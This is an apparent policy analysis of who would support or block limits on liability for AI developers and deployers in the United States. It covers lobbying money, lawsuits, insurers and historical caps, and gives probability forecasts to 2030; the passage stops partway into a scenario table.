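SB 3444 would do little for small businesses, because it would protect only frontier developers. A small firm that adapted a model for hospitals would get no help unless its own model was costly enough to qualify. The AI LEAD Act's rule on dismissing blameless deployers would help more small businesses, though not those that modify the models they use. Exempting small developers altogether would cost victims little compensation, because such firms can seldom pay much. But a small firm can still cause a large accident, and an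 exempt one would have less reason to prevent it or to buy insurance.

The strongest case for some limit on liability concerns open models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Developers can't watch how people use such a model, fix every copy or take it back. If they had to pay for whatever strangers did with their models, they would probably stop publishing them, and researchers and small companies would become more dependent on a few large firms. The counterargument is that publishing is a choice, and a developer may be careless to release a model if it knows users can easily strip out the safeguards.

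The proposals handle this mostly through exceptions for altered models. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would escape strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. This protection is narrow, because if a user removed the safeguards and the model then used a hacking skill it had learned from the developer, a court might find that both the user and the developer had contributed. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but not a company that uses open models to sell other services.

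The AI LEAD Act would also affect American businesses that run free models from abroad. A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. If the developer still could not be made to answer in an American court, the business running its model could be liable in its place. A clinic that chose a free foreign model to save money on billing could end up paying for the developer's mistakes, which would give it a good reason to buy from a company it could sue.

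## The organized groups on each side of AI liability

None of these proposals will pass without active support, and the groups with the most money, AI companies and their investors, have spent it mainly on other questions. In the 2026 elections, they fought over how strictly to regulate AI and whether Congress should override state laws. Injured families, their lawyers and state attorneys general have done more to press the question of who should pay for harm caused by AI. Insurers and businesses that use AI could still join either side.

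### Developers and their investors

Two networks of super PACs have handled most of the AI industry's election money. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage's guide to the groups involved in AI politics, *The AI Factions* (2026).

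The rival network, Public First, wants binding safety rules for the most advanced developers. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. Public First accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized Public First for being opaque about its own operations.

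AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that need not name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish those who favored strict rules.

Stan and Gage do not list a liability ceiling among either network's goals. The networks have argued about the override of state laws mostly as a question of regulation, but it could matter more to injured people than it sounds, since a broad override might cancel state liability statutes written for AI.

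Developers also disagree about liability. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the Illinois shield. Companies that publish their models have more to fear from strict liability than those that keep them private, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that the rule could curtail open-source development. He also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models. A closed developer could accept a liability rule that would drive its open competitors out of business, and might profit from it.

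Investors can lose the value of their shares but don't owe a company's victims anything more, so they care about liability mostly because a large judgment could wipe out a company they own, and the prospect of one lowers the value of its shares. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. If shares in the big developers end up in millions of retirement accounts, the industry will be able to speak for savers, who are much more sympathetic than venture capitalists.

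### What the money bought in November

Counts of the AI groups' election spending range from $72.3 million to $79 million, depending on which committees they include. Gage splits the lower figure into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules, although people often describe the pro-regulation side as outgunned.

| Network | Who is behind it | Result in the November elections |
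| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost its three bets on competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |
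| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive loss in November was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The industry's most expensive victory was in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. The network spent more than $8.1 million there against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

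The perfect records of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance are less impressive than they look. Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so their eleven wins involve ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and one race isn't enough to tell what effect the money had. The two networks also opposed each other in Florida, where Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First backed his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, as most Democrats in close races did.

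AI seems to have mattered to many voters without deciding many votes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that when a New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, less than 0.5 percent called AI or data centers the most important one. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor, but that question named the issue for respondents and combined AI with local disputes over power and land. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, but a vote against a data center because of electric bills doesn't show a view on AI liability.

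One set of ads came closer to addressing liability. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for voting in 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years. All four lost. The group's polling in those districts found that voters were more worried about that vote than about data centers, and that there was broad support for holding AI companies liable. The four had voted for a huge budget bill that contained the ban, and the Democratic wave might have beaten them anyway. Still, Republicans in competitive districts now have reason to expect similar ads if they vote to override state law again.

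Industry advertising, by contrast, often did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The groups presumably left AI out because they did not expect voters to like their cause.

Money could win a liability limit. Uber and California's trial lawyers each had more than $75 million ready for one state's fight over car-crash lawsuits, together about twice what all the AI groups spent on races for Congress. Anthropic's $40 million gift is about 0.25% of its $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026. The company lost $80.7 billion in the same period, but it could easily give ten times the gift if it thought a law was worth it.

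The industry's donors may be less willing to give than they were. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Altman has said that AI money in politics is clearly not working. The network has just over $20 million left, and both it and Public First say they will return in 2028.

### Would the administration accept a ceiling?

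Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest statement of the administration's position when he told Congress in September that AI will be safest if its creators are "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. President Trump has gone further in rejecting rules, and Eastland reports that he wants the Justice Department to step in if models get out of hand.

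Bessent has also refused AI companies a liability shield. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that he complained the companies had warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government to relieve them of liability. He called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people". She describes different public requests, with Amodei calling for legally binding safety standards and help coordinating them across countries, and Altman calling for government guardrails.

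Whether the refusal covers ceilings depends on what kind of ceiling Congress offers.

- **Immunity for developers that meet conditions.** Bessent rejected this almost by name.
- **A ceiling with federal money above it**, as Congress gave nuclear reactor owners in 1957. He rejected the principle when he said the government could not absolve the companies and take responsibility itself.
- **A ceiling with required private insurance**, as Amtrak has. He has not addressed it. Companies would still pay for everything up to the limit, so he could accept it without openly contradicting himself.
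- **An override of state AI laws.** The administration has pursued this. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan recalls that the White House sought a ban on state AI laws in a defense bill. After that effort failed, it told the Justice Department to take action against states with AI laws of their own.

The last item is the least consistent with the rest, because an administration that relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe would, if it got its way on state laws, probably block states from making those lawsuits easier to win. The liability that Bessent and Sacks praise is current law, with its gaps. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized the Illinois shield, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a person and that "no one could be liable under current law". Such a gap would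 leave victims without compensation, just as a liability cap of zero would.

The position is also useful to the administration now, so it's hard to know how firm it is. Officials who don't want safety rules need to be able to say that something else restrains the companies. If Congress passed rules anyway, officials would lose that reason to oppose a shield, and developers could ask for one in exchange for complying. A disaster could change the position faster. In 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability less than two weeks after the hijackings. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the political backlash after a catastrophic incident, according to an Axios report that Kahn cites.

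### A Democratic Congress from January

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. They plan bills on data centers' electricity costs, independent testing of AI systems and companies' liability for harm. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Her deputy chief of staff said she will press for liability legislation, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Trahan writes that Americans "want to know who will be responsible" when an AI agent acts on its own and hurts them.

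Trump would probably veto a bill that imposed new duties. In September he blamed talk of AI's dangers on a "SICK conspiracy" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). If every Democrat voted for the bill and every seat were filled, ending a filibuster would still take six Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans.

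A narrow liability bill might escape a veto because Trump would have to explain why he was rejecting what Bessent recommended. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has already sponsored liability bills with Democrats, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has distanced himself from Trump's stance on AI. Democrats could also attach the bill to annual legislation that Congress must pass. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate".

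The other side can also attach its provisions to bills that Congress wants for other reasons, which is how both Amtrak's liability ceiling and its later increase passed. But from January, Democratic committee chairs will decide first what goes into such bills. Even in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the Republicans' own budget bill. Democrats can therefore block a broad federal shield, and Trump can make a broad federal right to sue very hard to pass. If neither gives way, most injury claims will stay under state law.

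### Families, their lawyers and the attorneys general

Most of the people who have drawn public attention to AI injuries are parents. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. A few weeks later Matthew Raine testified about Adam at a Senate hearing, alongside other parents who had sued chatbot companies. OpenAI argued in court that Adam's misuse of the product had contributed to his death. That may be an ordinary legal defense, but the company would not want to blame a dead child in a campaign advertisement.

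By October 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight state attorneys general sued it on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

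Hashim and Irwin note that the states modeled their case on New Mexico's consumer-protection suit against Meta. In such a suit, the state sues in its own name over misleading or unfair business practices. It usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. The penalties can also be large. If a state's law allowed $5,000 per violation and a court counted 100,000 underage accounts as violations, the company would owe $500 million. A cap on injury damages would not normally limit that sum, which would go to the state and not to the families.

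Attorneys general would remain a check on developers under a damages cap. Most are elected, so they gain politically from suing on behalf of sympathetic victims. They are less dependable allies of injured people in general. The Florida attorney general's office that sued OpenAI also asked a federal appeals court to throw out or cut the Autopilot verdict against Tesla. Suing a chatbot company on behalf of children is popular in both parties, but the parties still disagree about large jury awards.

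Trial lawyers have the most direct stake, because they earn a share of what their clients collect. A cap on damages for pain and suffering would hurt them most in the cases that get the most attention. Suppose a jury values a teenager's death at $500,000 in financial loss and $9 million in other harm. A lawyer on a one-third fee would earn about $3.2 million. If the law capped damages for the other harm at $250,000, the total award would fall to $750,000 and the lawyer's fee to $250,000. That might not pay for the experts needed to examine how a large model works, so few lawyers would take similar cases.

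Parents who had lost children would testify against a cap that covered their claims, and legislators would find it hard to vote against them. A cap that applied only to catastrophes would not affect those claims, and the victims of a future catastrophe could not testify against it. Developers who want protection therefore have a good political reason to seek it only for catastrophes, as in the Illinois bill.

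Winning the right to sue is not enough if the defendant has no money. Kahn reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued, has filed for bankruptcy. It and Google had agreed in January 2026 to settle some of those suits. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders are typically paid first, and people with injury claims share what is left with other creditors. If $20 million remained for $100 million of such claims, each victim would get 20 cents on the dollar. Parents' groups have concentrated on age checks and safety features for chatbots, but requiring chatbot companies to carry a minimum amount of insurance would help families like these more than unlimited liability for a company that can't pay.

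### What the safety groups might trade

AI safety groups want companies to prevent harm, and many see lawsuits as one tool among several. In September, 20 organizations sent the Senate a list of minimum demands, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signers included safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, consumer groups such as Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding federal safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further, but they did not ask for liability.

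A developer could see a possible bargain in that list, accepting mandatory standards and audits in exchange for a limit on lawsuits. Some of the signers might agree, since damages paid afterward are of little use to a group that thinks AI could kill everyone. But Public Citizen opposed the cap on Amtrak passengers' claims in 1997, and the Future of Life Institute, which also signed, is promoting strict liability for catastrophes. The coalition has stayed together partly because nobody has offered it this bargain.

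The safety groups' political allies would also have to defend the trade to voters. Tomorrow Together is spending $1.1 million on research into how Democrats should talk about AI, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). A party that wants to be known for standing up to AI companies would gain little by protecting them from lawsuits, however good the safety standards it got in return.

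### Insurers are excluding what they can't price

California's malpractice cap in 1975 and the wave of state limits in the mid-1980s followed sudden shortages of liability insurance. There are some early signs of a shortage in AI coverage. Verisk has written optional AI exclusions for the whole industry, and some insurers have drafted their own. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its version yet.

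Insurers exclude a risk when they can't estimate its cost. Suppose a small business wants to insure against a $1 million claim caused by its AI agent. If the yearly chance of such a claim is 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs about $1,000 a year before expenses. If the chance is 1 in 50, it needs $20,000. An insurer that doesn't know which is right can avoid the problem by excluding AI from the policy, since it may lose money at the low price and will attract mostly customers who expect claims at the high one.

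An exclusion could leave the café owner in the earlier example paying for a lawyer as well as the damage, since insurers usually don't have to defend claims they don't cover. Many owners would learn about the exclusion only after the wholesaler sued. The wholesaler's lawyer, finding that the café's insurance didn't cover the claim, would turn to the bookkeeping service or the AI developer.

This is not yet a crisis like the earlier ones, because insurers can still choose to cover AI and a few specialize in it. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. The earlier shortages also affected people who could not work without insurance, such as anesthesiologists and day-care operators, whereas a café could stop using AI and do its own invoices. A shortage would probably first affect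 small AI companies that sell to hospitals and banks, because large customers often refuse to sign contracts with uninsured suppliers.

Insurers would like predictable awards, which explains why their main trade association joined the brief against the Tesla verdict. But an insurer that has paid a café's claim wants to recover the money from the developer, and a liability shield for developers would prevent that. Judging by car insurance, insurers also would not welcome a law that made people buy their product. They are most likely to support a liability cap that covers every defendant and doesn't require insurers to sell coverage.

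### The businesses that could change sides

Deployers are the group most likely to decide the outcome, because they can plausibly join either coalition. Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines already use AI agents, Eastland reports, though how much responsibility they would share with developers is unsettled. A hospital or store that expects to bear most of the cost has reason to want a law that makes developers pay, but also a cap on liability that covers everyone, including itself.

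In an invented example, a company's AI tools cause $60,000 of successful claims a year, of which the company pays $40,000 and the developer $20,000. One law would make the developer pay 90 percent of every claim. Another would keep the present split but impose a ceiling that halves all payments. The developer would pass some of its gain or loss on to the company through its prices, and the choice between the laws depends on how much.

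| Share of liability costs the developer passes on | Company's yearly cost if the developer pays 90 percent | Company's yearly cost under a ceiling for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| A quarter | $14,500 | $17,500 |
| Half | $23,000 | $15,000 |
| All | $40,000 | $10,000 |

If developers pass on less than about a third of their liability costs to customers, the company does better if they pay. Above that, it does better with a ceiling. If they pass on everything, making the developer pay saves the company nothing, because its subscription price rises by the $34,000 it no longer owes in claims. Both businesses do better in the ceiling column only because victims collect $30,000 less.

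Large customers that can bargain over prices or switch to another model are therefore more natural allies of the victims than small ones that pay the list price. But a small company might gladly pay more for its subscription to avoid the risk of a ruinous judgment. Kahn also suggests that strict liability might hurt deployers by pushing AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes anyway may prefer to run the service itself.

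Hospitals and doctors lean toward making developers pay. In a 2019 policy, the American Medical Association said that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and should carry malpractice insurance for them. Doctors would probably fight a federal shield like the RISE Act, which would leave them to face a patient's lawsuit alone. But their state associations have been among the most effective lobbies for caps on damages, and a bill that protected both doctors and developers could win their support. Hospitals have the same two interests, and because they employ many of the doctors, they would often pay for the doctors' liability as well as their own.

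The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the most likely broker of such a deal. It usually spends more on federal lobbying than almost any other organization, and its members include companies that build AI, companies that use it and insurers of both. It can therefore support lowering costs for all its members more easily than shifting costs from one to another. It also has practice at this, as its joint brief in the Tesla appeal showed.

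Small businesses would be the obvious public face of a campaign to cap AI liability, as they were in the campaign for liability limits in the 1980s. An uninsured café owner sued over something an AI program did could argue for a cap more persuasively than any AI executive, but she could also argue that the company that built the program should pay. If the senators who want to hold users as well as developers liable get their way, small businesses will also need protection from Congress, and developers will have a reason to offer to include them in the protection they seek for themselves.

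## Forecast of the limits likely by 2030

An alliance between developers and small businesses is one of three that could decide AI liability by 2030. Congress will probably not pass a special limit on lawsuits against AI companies by then; the chance that it does is about one in seven. The chance that at least one state shields developers is about one in three. These and all the probabilities below are judgments based on how often such limits passed for other industries, adjusted for who wants one now and who can block it.

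### Seventeen limits compared

The table lists 17 attempts to limit injury claims. It includes California's car insurance minimum because a low minimum often works like a limit.

| Limit | Whom voters seem to have identified with | Price or supply shock? | Given in return | Main opposition | Passed? | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceilings on death claims, from the 1840s | Bereaved families | No | A new right to sue | Drafters of state constitutions | In a dozen states | Eight states had bans by 1913 |
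| Guest statutes, from 1927 | Drivers giving lifts | No | Nothing | Little at first | In at least 27 states | Nearly all gone by 1998 |
| Warsaw airline ceiling, 1934 | Neither side, since few had flown | No | No need to prove fault | Little at first | Yes | Airlines gave it up by 1997 |
| Nuclear accidents, 1957 | Unclear | Yes | $500 million of federal cover | Little | Yes | Still in force |
| California car minimum, 1967 | People paying premiums | No | Some cover for victims | Little before 2020 | Yes | Unchanged until 2025 |
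| No-fault car insurance, 1970s | People paying premiums | Yes | Prompt payment | Trial lawyers | In nearly two dozen states | Some repeals after 1988 |
| California malpractice cap, 1975 | Doctors and their patients | Yes | Nothing direct | Trial lawyers | Yes | First raised in 2023 |
| Montreal Protocols, 1983 | Airline passengers | No | Higher payments without proof of fault | Consumer groups, lawyers | No | |
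| Vaccine injuries, 1986 | Parents | Yes | A no-fault fund | Parents' group, which bargained | Yes | Still in force |
| California's Proposition 104, 1988 | People paying premiums | Yes | Prompt payment | Trial lawyers, Nader | No | |
| Small planes, 1994 | Plane owners | Yes | A promise to restart production | Trial lawyers | Yes | Still in force |
| Section 230, 1996 | People who post online | No | Nothing | Little | Yes | Still in force |
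| Amtrak ceiling, 1997 | Train riders | Yes | $200 million of cover | Consumer groups | Yes | In force, raised in 2015 |
| Airlines after September 11, 2001 | Travelers and bereaved families | Yes | A federal fund | Little | Yes | Covers those attacks only |
| Texas malpractice cap, 2003 | Doctors and their patients | Yes | Nothing direct | Trial lawyers | Yes | Still in force |
| Gun makers, 2005 | Gun owners | No | A safety device with each handgun | Gun-control groups | Yes | Still in force |
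| New York car injuries, 2026 | People paying premiums | Yes | Limits on insurers' profits | Trial lawyers | Yes | New |

In most cases, voters sided with customers. In 11 of the 17, voters were thinking at least partly of the people who bought the product or paid the premiums, and ten of those 11 limits passed. Voters did not have to like the company to approve a limit. The exception, Proposition 104, promised lower premiums but came from the insurers, whom voters distrusted.

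This pattern is weaker than it looks. Guessing that every limit in the table would pass gives the right answer in 15 of 17 cases. Guessing that limits pass only when voters side with customers gives the right answer in 11, and misses five limits that passed without that sympathy. Most of those five drew little public attention, as Wilson's client politics would predict.

Identification may do more to explain how long a limit lasts. All ten limits that passed with customers' sympathy are still law in some form, while three of the other five have ended or been weakened. Those three are also the oldest in the table, so age could explain the difference just as well.

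Compensation for victims doesn't predict whether a limit passes either. All seven limits that gave victims neither money nor an easier claim passed, and the two that failed both offered victims something. Legislators probably add compensation when the victims' side is strong enough to block a bill that lacks it.

A sudden shock seems mainly to affect how quickly lawmakers limit liability. Congress capped the airlines' liability less than two weeks after the September 11 attacks, and California's doctors got their cap within months of receiving notices of higher premiums. The aircraft makers' problem built up gradually, and they waited eight years for a limit after first asking Congress. The first federal bill to shield AI developers was introduced in June 2025, so an eight-year wait would end in 2033.

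### Three coalitions that could win

Injured people, trial lawyers and state attorneys general would set no limit on liability. They might write something like the model state bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). That bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does $1 billion of property damage, whether in one event or over 12 months. It would give trial lawyers class actions and attorneys general civil penalties, so both groups would have a reason to support it. It also exempts deployers and users from the new liability, which removes one reason for them to side with developers.

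However, because of its thresholds, the institute's bill would not help the 120 seriously injured patients in the earlier hospital example unless a court decided that the hospital was critical infrastructure. Otherwise, they would have to prove negligence or a defect, as they do now. The summary also mentions no insurance requirement, so victims of a bankrupt developer could win in court and still collect little.

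The coalition would have to decide what to do about deployers. The institute's companion bill on product liability would let courts hold them jointly liable with developers. Courts would judge whether a model is defective by its human controls, security and testing before release (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Victims would have more defendants to collect from, but hospitals and shops would have a reason to oppose the bill.

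Opposition also comes from concern over open models, because a developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would stay strictly liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe involving a copy or altered version.

This coalition is strongest in the states. There is about an 85 percent chance that by the end of 2028 at least one state will enact a new law that gives people a right to sue AI developers over injuries or removes one of the developers' defenses. But even friendly states have held back. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that Governor Newsom of California vetoed a 2024 bill that focused on liability. A year later he signed one that requires safety reports and caps penalties at $1 million. In Washington, the Democratic committee chairs will at least be able to invite victims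 to testify. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already called for AI executives to testify under oath, AsiaOne reports.

Developers could instead join with deployers and users who fear lawsuits or higher prices. This coalition would probably seek a liability ceiling or safe harbor for everyone who built or used a system that met a safety standard, with an insurance minimum to answer critics. It would need a different bill from the RISE Act, which would protect developers but leave professionals who use their systems, such as doctors, open to lawsuits.

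Lower prices are unlikely to win over ordinary customers. A $20-a-month AI subscription costs $240 a year, so its price would have to fall by 79 percent to save a customer the $190 that New York drivers expected from this year's changes. Lawsuits almost certainly don't account for that much of the price. Small businesses that lose their insurance cover would have much more at stake, so the coalition depends on them.

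The third possibility is an alliance between developers and a federal government that wants to protect a strategic industry. It would write a law like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, capping what developers owe and using federal money to compensate victims for damages above the cap. It might also block some state lawsuits in exchange for federal testing of models.

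The Trump administration has so far refused the central part of that bargain. Bessent ruled out liability exemptions in September, according to Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In one sign of flexibility, the president's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Like a safe harbor, this would offer leniency in exchange for disclosure. But Emergent sells software and is a weak source, and the reported change concerns action by federal agencies, not suits by victims.

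Even people who want one national rulebook have mostly left injury suits alone. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, drafted a statute that would restrict state rules on how developers build models but expressly preserve state authority over common law, which includes most injury claims. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override state frontier-AI laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but Hashim reports that it exempts child safety and other laws. The ban on suspensions would be a large concession to developers, but it would not limit damages.

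A financial crisis in the industry could lead Congress to cap liability. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. If a slump threatened a developer that the military or millions of businesses relied on, Congress might write a rescue bill, as it did for Amtrak, that could include a liability ceiling.

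### The probabilities

Seven of the limits in the table are federal laws passed since 1957 for a single industry, or about one a decade. At that rate, the expected number of new ones in the four years to the end of 2030 is 0.4. If AI is as likely to get the next one as all other industries combined, the expected number for AI is 0.2, which means about an 18 percent chance of at least one.

The forecast for federal limits is a little lower, at 14 percent, because Democrats will control the committees until January 2029 and the administration has rejected a liability shield. The forecast would be even lower, but a new president takes office that month and AI will probably matter more to voters by then.

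| Limit | What has to happen | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal dollar ceiling | A federal law sets a maximum, as a sum or a formula, on the damages private plaintiffs can recover from AI developers | 1% | 5% |
| Federal conditional safe harbor | A federal law bars private damages claims against developers that meet stated conditions, or makes victims prove something worse than negligence | 3% | 9% |
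| State safe harbor | At least one state passes a law of that kind | 20% | 35% |
| Required developer insurance | A federal or state law makes AI developers carry liability insurance or equivalent security | 5% | 15% |
| Limit protecting individual users | A federal or state law bars or caps injury claims by third parties against people who used AI for personal purposes and meant no harm | 3% | 10% |
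| Federal preemption of state injury suits | A federal law bars or limits damages claims that state law would otherwise allow against AI developers, deployers or users | 5% | 14% |

A law counts if a president or governor signs it after December 5, 2026 and by December 31 of the year shown, or if legislators pass it over a veto in that period. It counts even if it takes effect later or a court blocks it. It must single out AI, so a cap on all malpractice awards doesn't count. Laws about one kind of product, such as self-driving cars, and caps on penalties owed to the government don't count either. Neither does a rule that only presumes a developer was careful, because a victim can still prove otherwise.

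Federal preemption drafts often preserve "generally applicable" state laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* discusses how unsettled that phrase is. A federal law with such a clause therefore counts as preemption only if a federal appeals court rules by the deadline that the law blocks an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

The federal numbers are low partly because any AI bill is hard to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Before the midterms, the Institute for Law & AI discussed a possible deal to override state AI laws and thought the most likely outcome was that "nothing will come of this opportunity". A federal safe harbor is more likely than a federal ceiling because a safe harbor bill already exists and legislators can present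 it as a reward for safety.

States are more likely to act because there are so many of them. If ten states each had a 1 percent chance a year of passing a safe harbor, the chance that at least one would pass it would be about 18 percent after two years and 33 percent after four. Some might pass one to attract companies. On November 6, Trump said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, though he gave no details. The Illinois bill's failure to reach a floor vote is a reason not to put the odds much higher.

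Required insurance has a better chance than its lack of organized support suggests. Insurers have historically disliked such laws, and the safety and consumer groups that sent the Senate their minimum demands did not ask for an insurance requirement. But a legislature that wanted to cap developers' liability would need to offer victims something in return, and Amtrak's liability cap came with an insurance requirement. If 60 percent of federal caps would include such a requirement, that accounts for three of the forecast's 15 percentage points. Most of the rest comes from states that might require insurance without a cap.

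Protection for individual users has little support so far because few people have been sued over what their AI agents did. The Future of Life Institute's exemption for users would not count as such protection, since it spares them only from the bill's new liability and leaves existing claims against them in place.

Any federal ceiling or safe harbor would take away claims that state law allows, so preemption must be at least as likely as either. The chance of a ceiling, a safe harbor or both by 2030 is 11 percent, assuming a 3 percent chance that Congress passes both. Federal laws that would block claims in some other way, for example by protecting only users, add 3 percentage points, so the chance of preemption is 14 percent. By 2028, the chance of a ceiling, a safe harbor or both is about 4 percent, and other laws bring the chance of preemption to 5 percent.

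The chance of at least one of the state safe harbor, the limit for users and federal preemption by 2030 is probably about 45 percent. It would be 50 percent if the three were independent, but the same events would make all of them more likely or all of them less likely.

### Public forecasts and markets

The closest public prediction markets cover AI regulation in general, and their prices from months ago are a poor guide to the present. In early June 2026, traders on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, gave a 17 percent chance that a law regulating AI would pass by January 1, 2027, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, which republishes market prices. Only about $7,100 had been traded. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* shows that prices on Polymarket, another exchange, implied a 9 percent chance of an AI safety law. Events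 over the summer made AI safety a much bigger issue, but Congress still had not passed such a law by early December.

Forecasters have been right to expect little from Congress. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the federal government would enact substantive AI regulation before January 1, 2026. The crowd's final estimate was a 1 percent chance, and the government did not enact any.

In March 2026, the price on a play-money Manifold market implied a 24 percent chance that Congress would override at least some state AI regulation by January 3, 2027 (*Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*). Only 13 people had traded. Even a narrow override would count, including the clause in the RISE Act.

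The most relevant prediction market, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, is about a broad federal ban before 2030 that would have to cover state liability rules. Its probability was 34 percent in December 2025, with five traders. That is now much too high, and about 8 percent is reasonable for a ban that broad. Republicans have lost Congress, and even Celeste Maloy, a Republican backer of the SAFE AI Act, praised it for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, in the statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

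A narrower law overriding some state rules written for AI, such as requirements to publish safety reports, has about a 15 percent chance of passing by the end of 2028 and 30 percent by the end of 2030. It could be part of a bargain over federal safety standards. These figures are higher than those for preemption in the table because most such laws would leave ordinary injury suits alone.

### Events that would change the forecast

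The next table shows how the 2030 probabilities would move if one of four things happened. The first three columns after the baseline assume that the event occurs by the end of 2028:

- A mass-casualty event means that investigators find an AI system helped cause at least 50 deaths in a single event in the United States.
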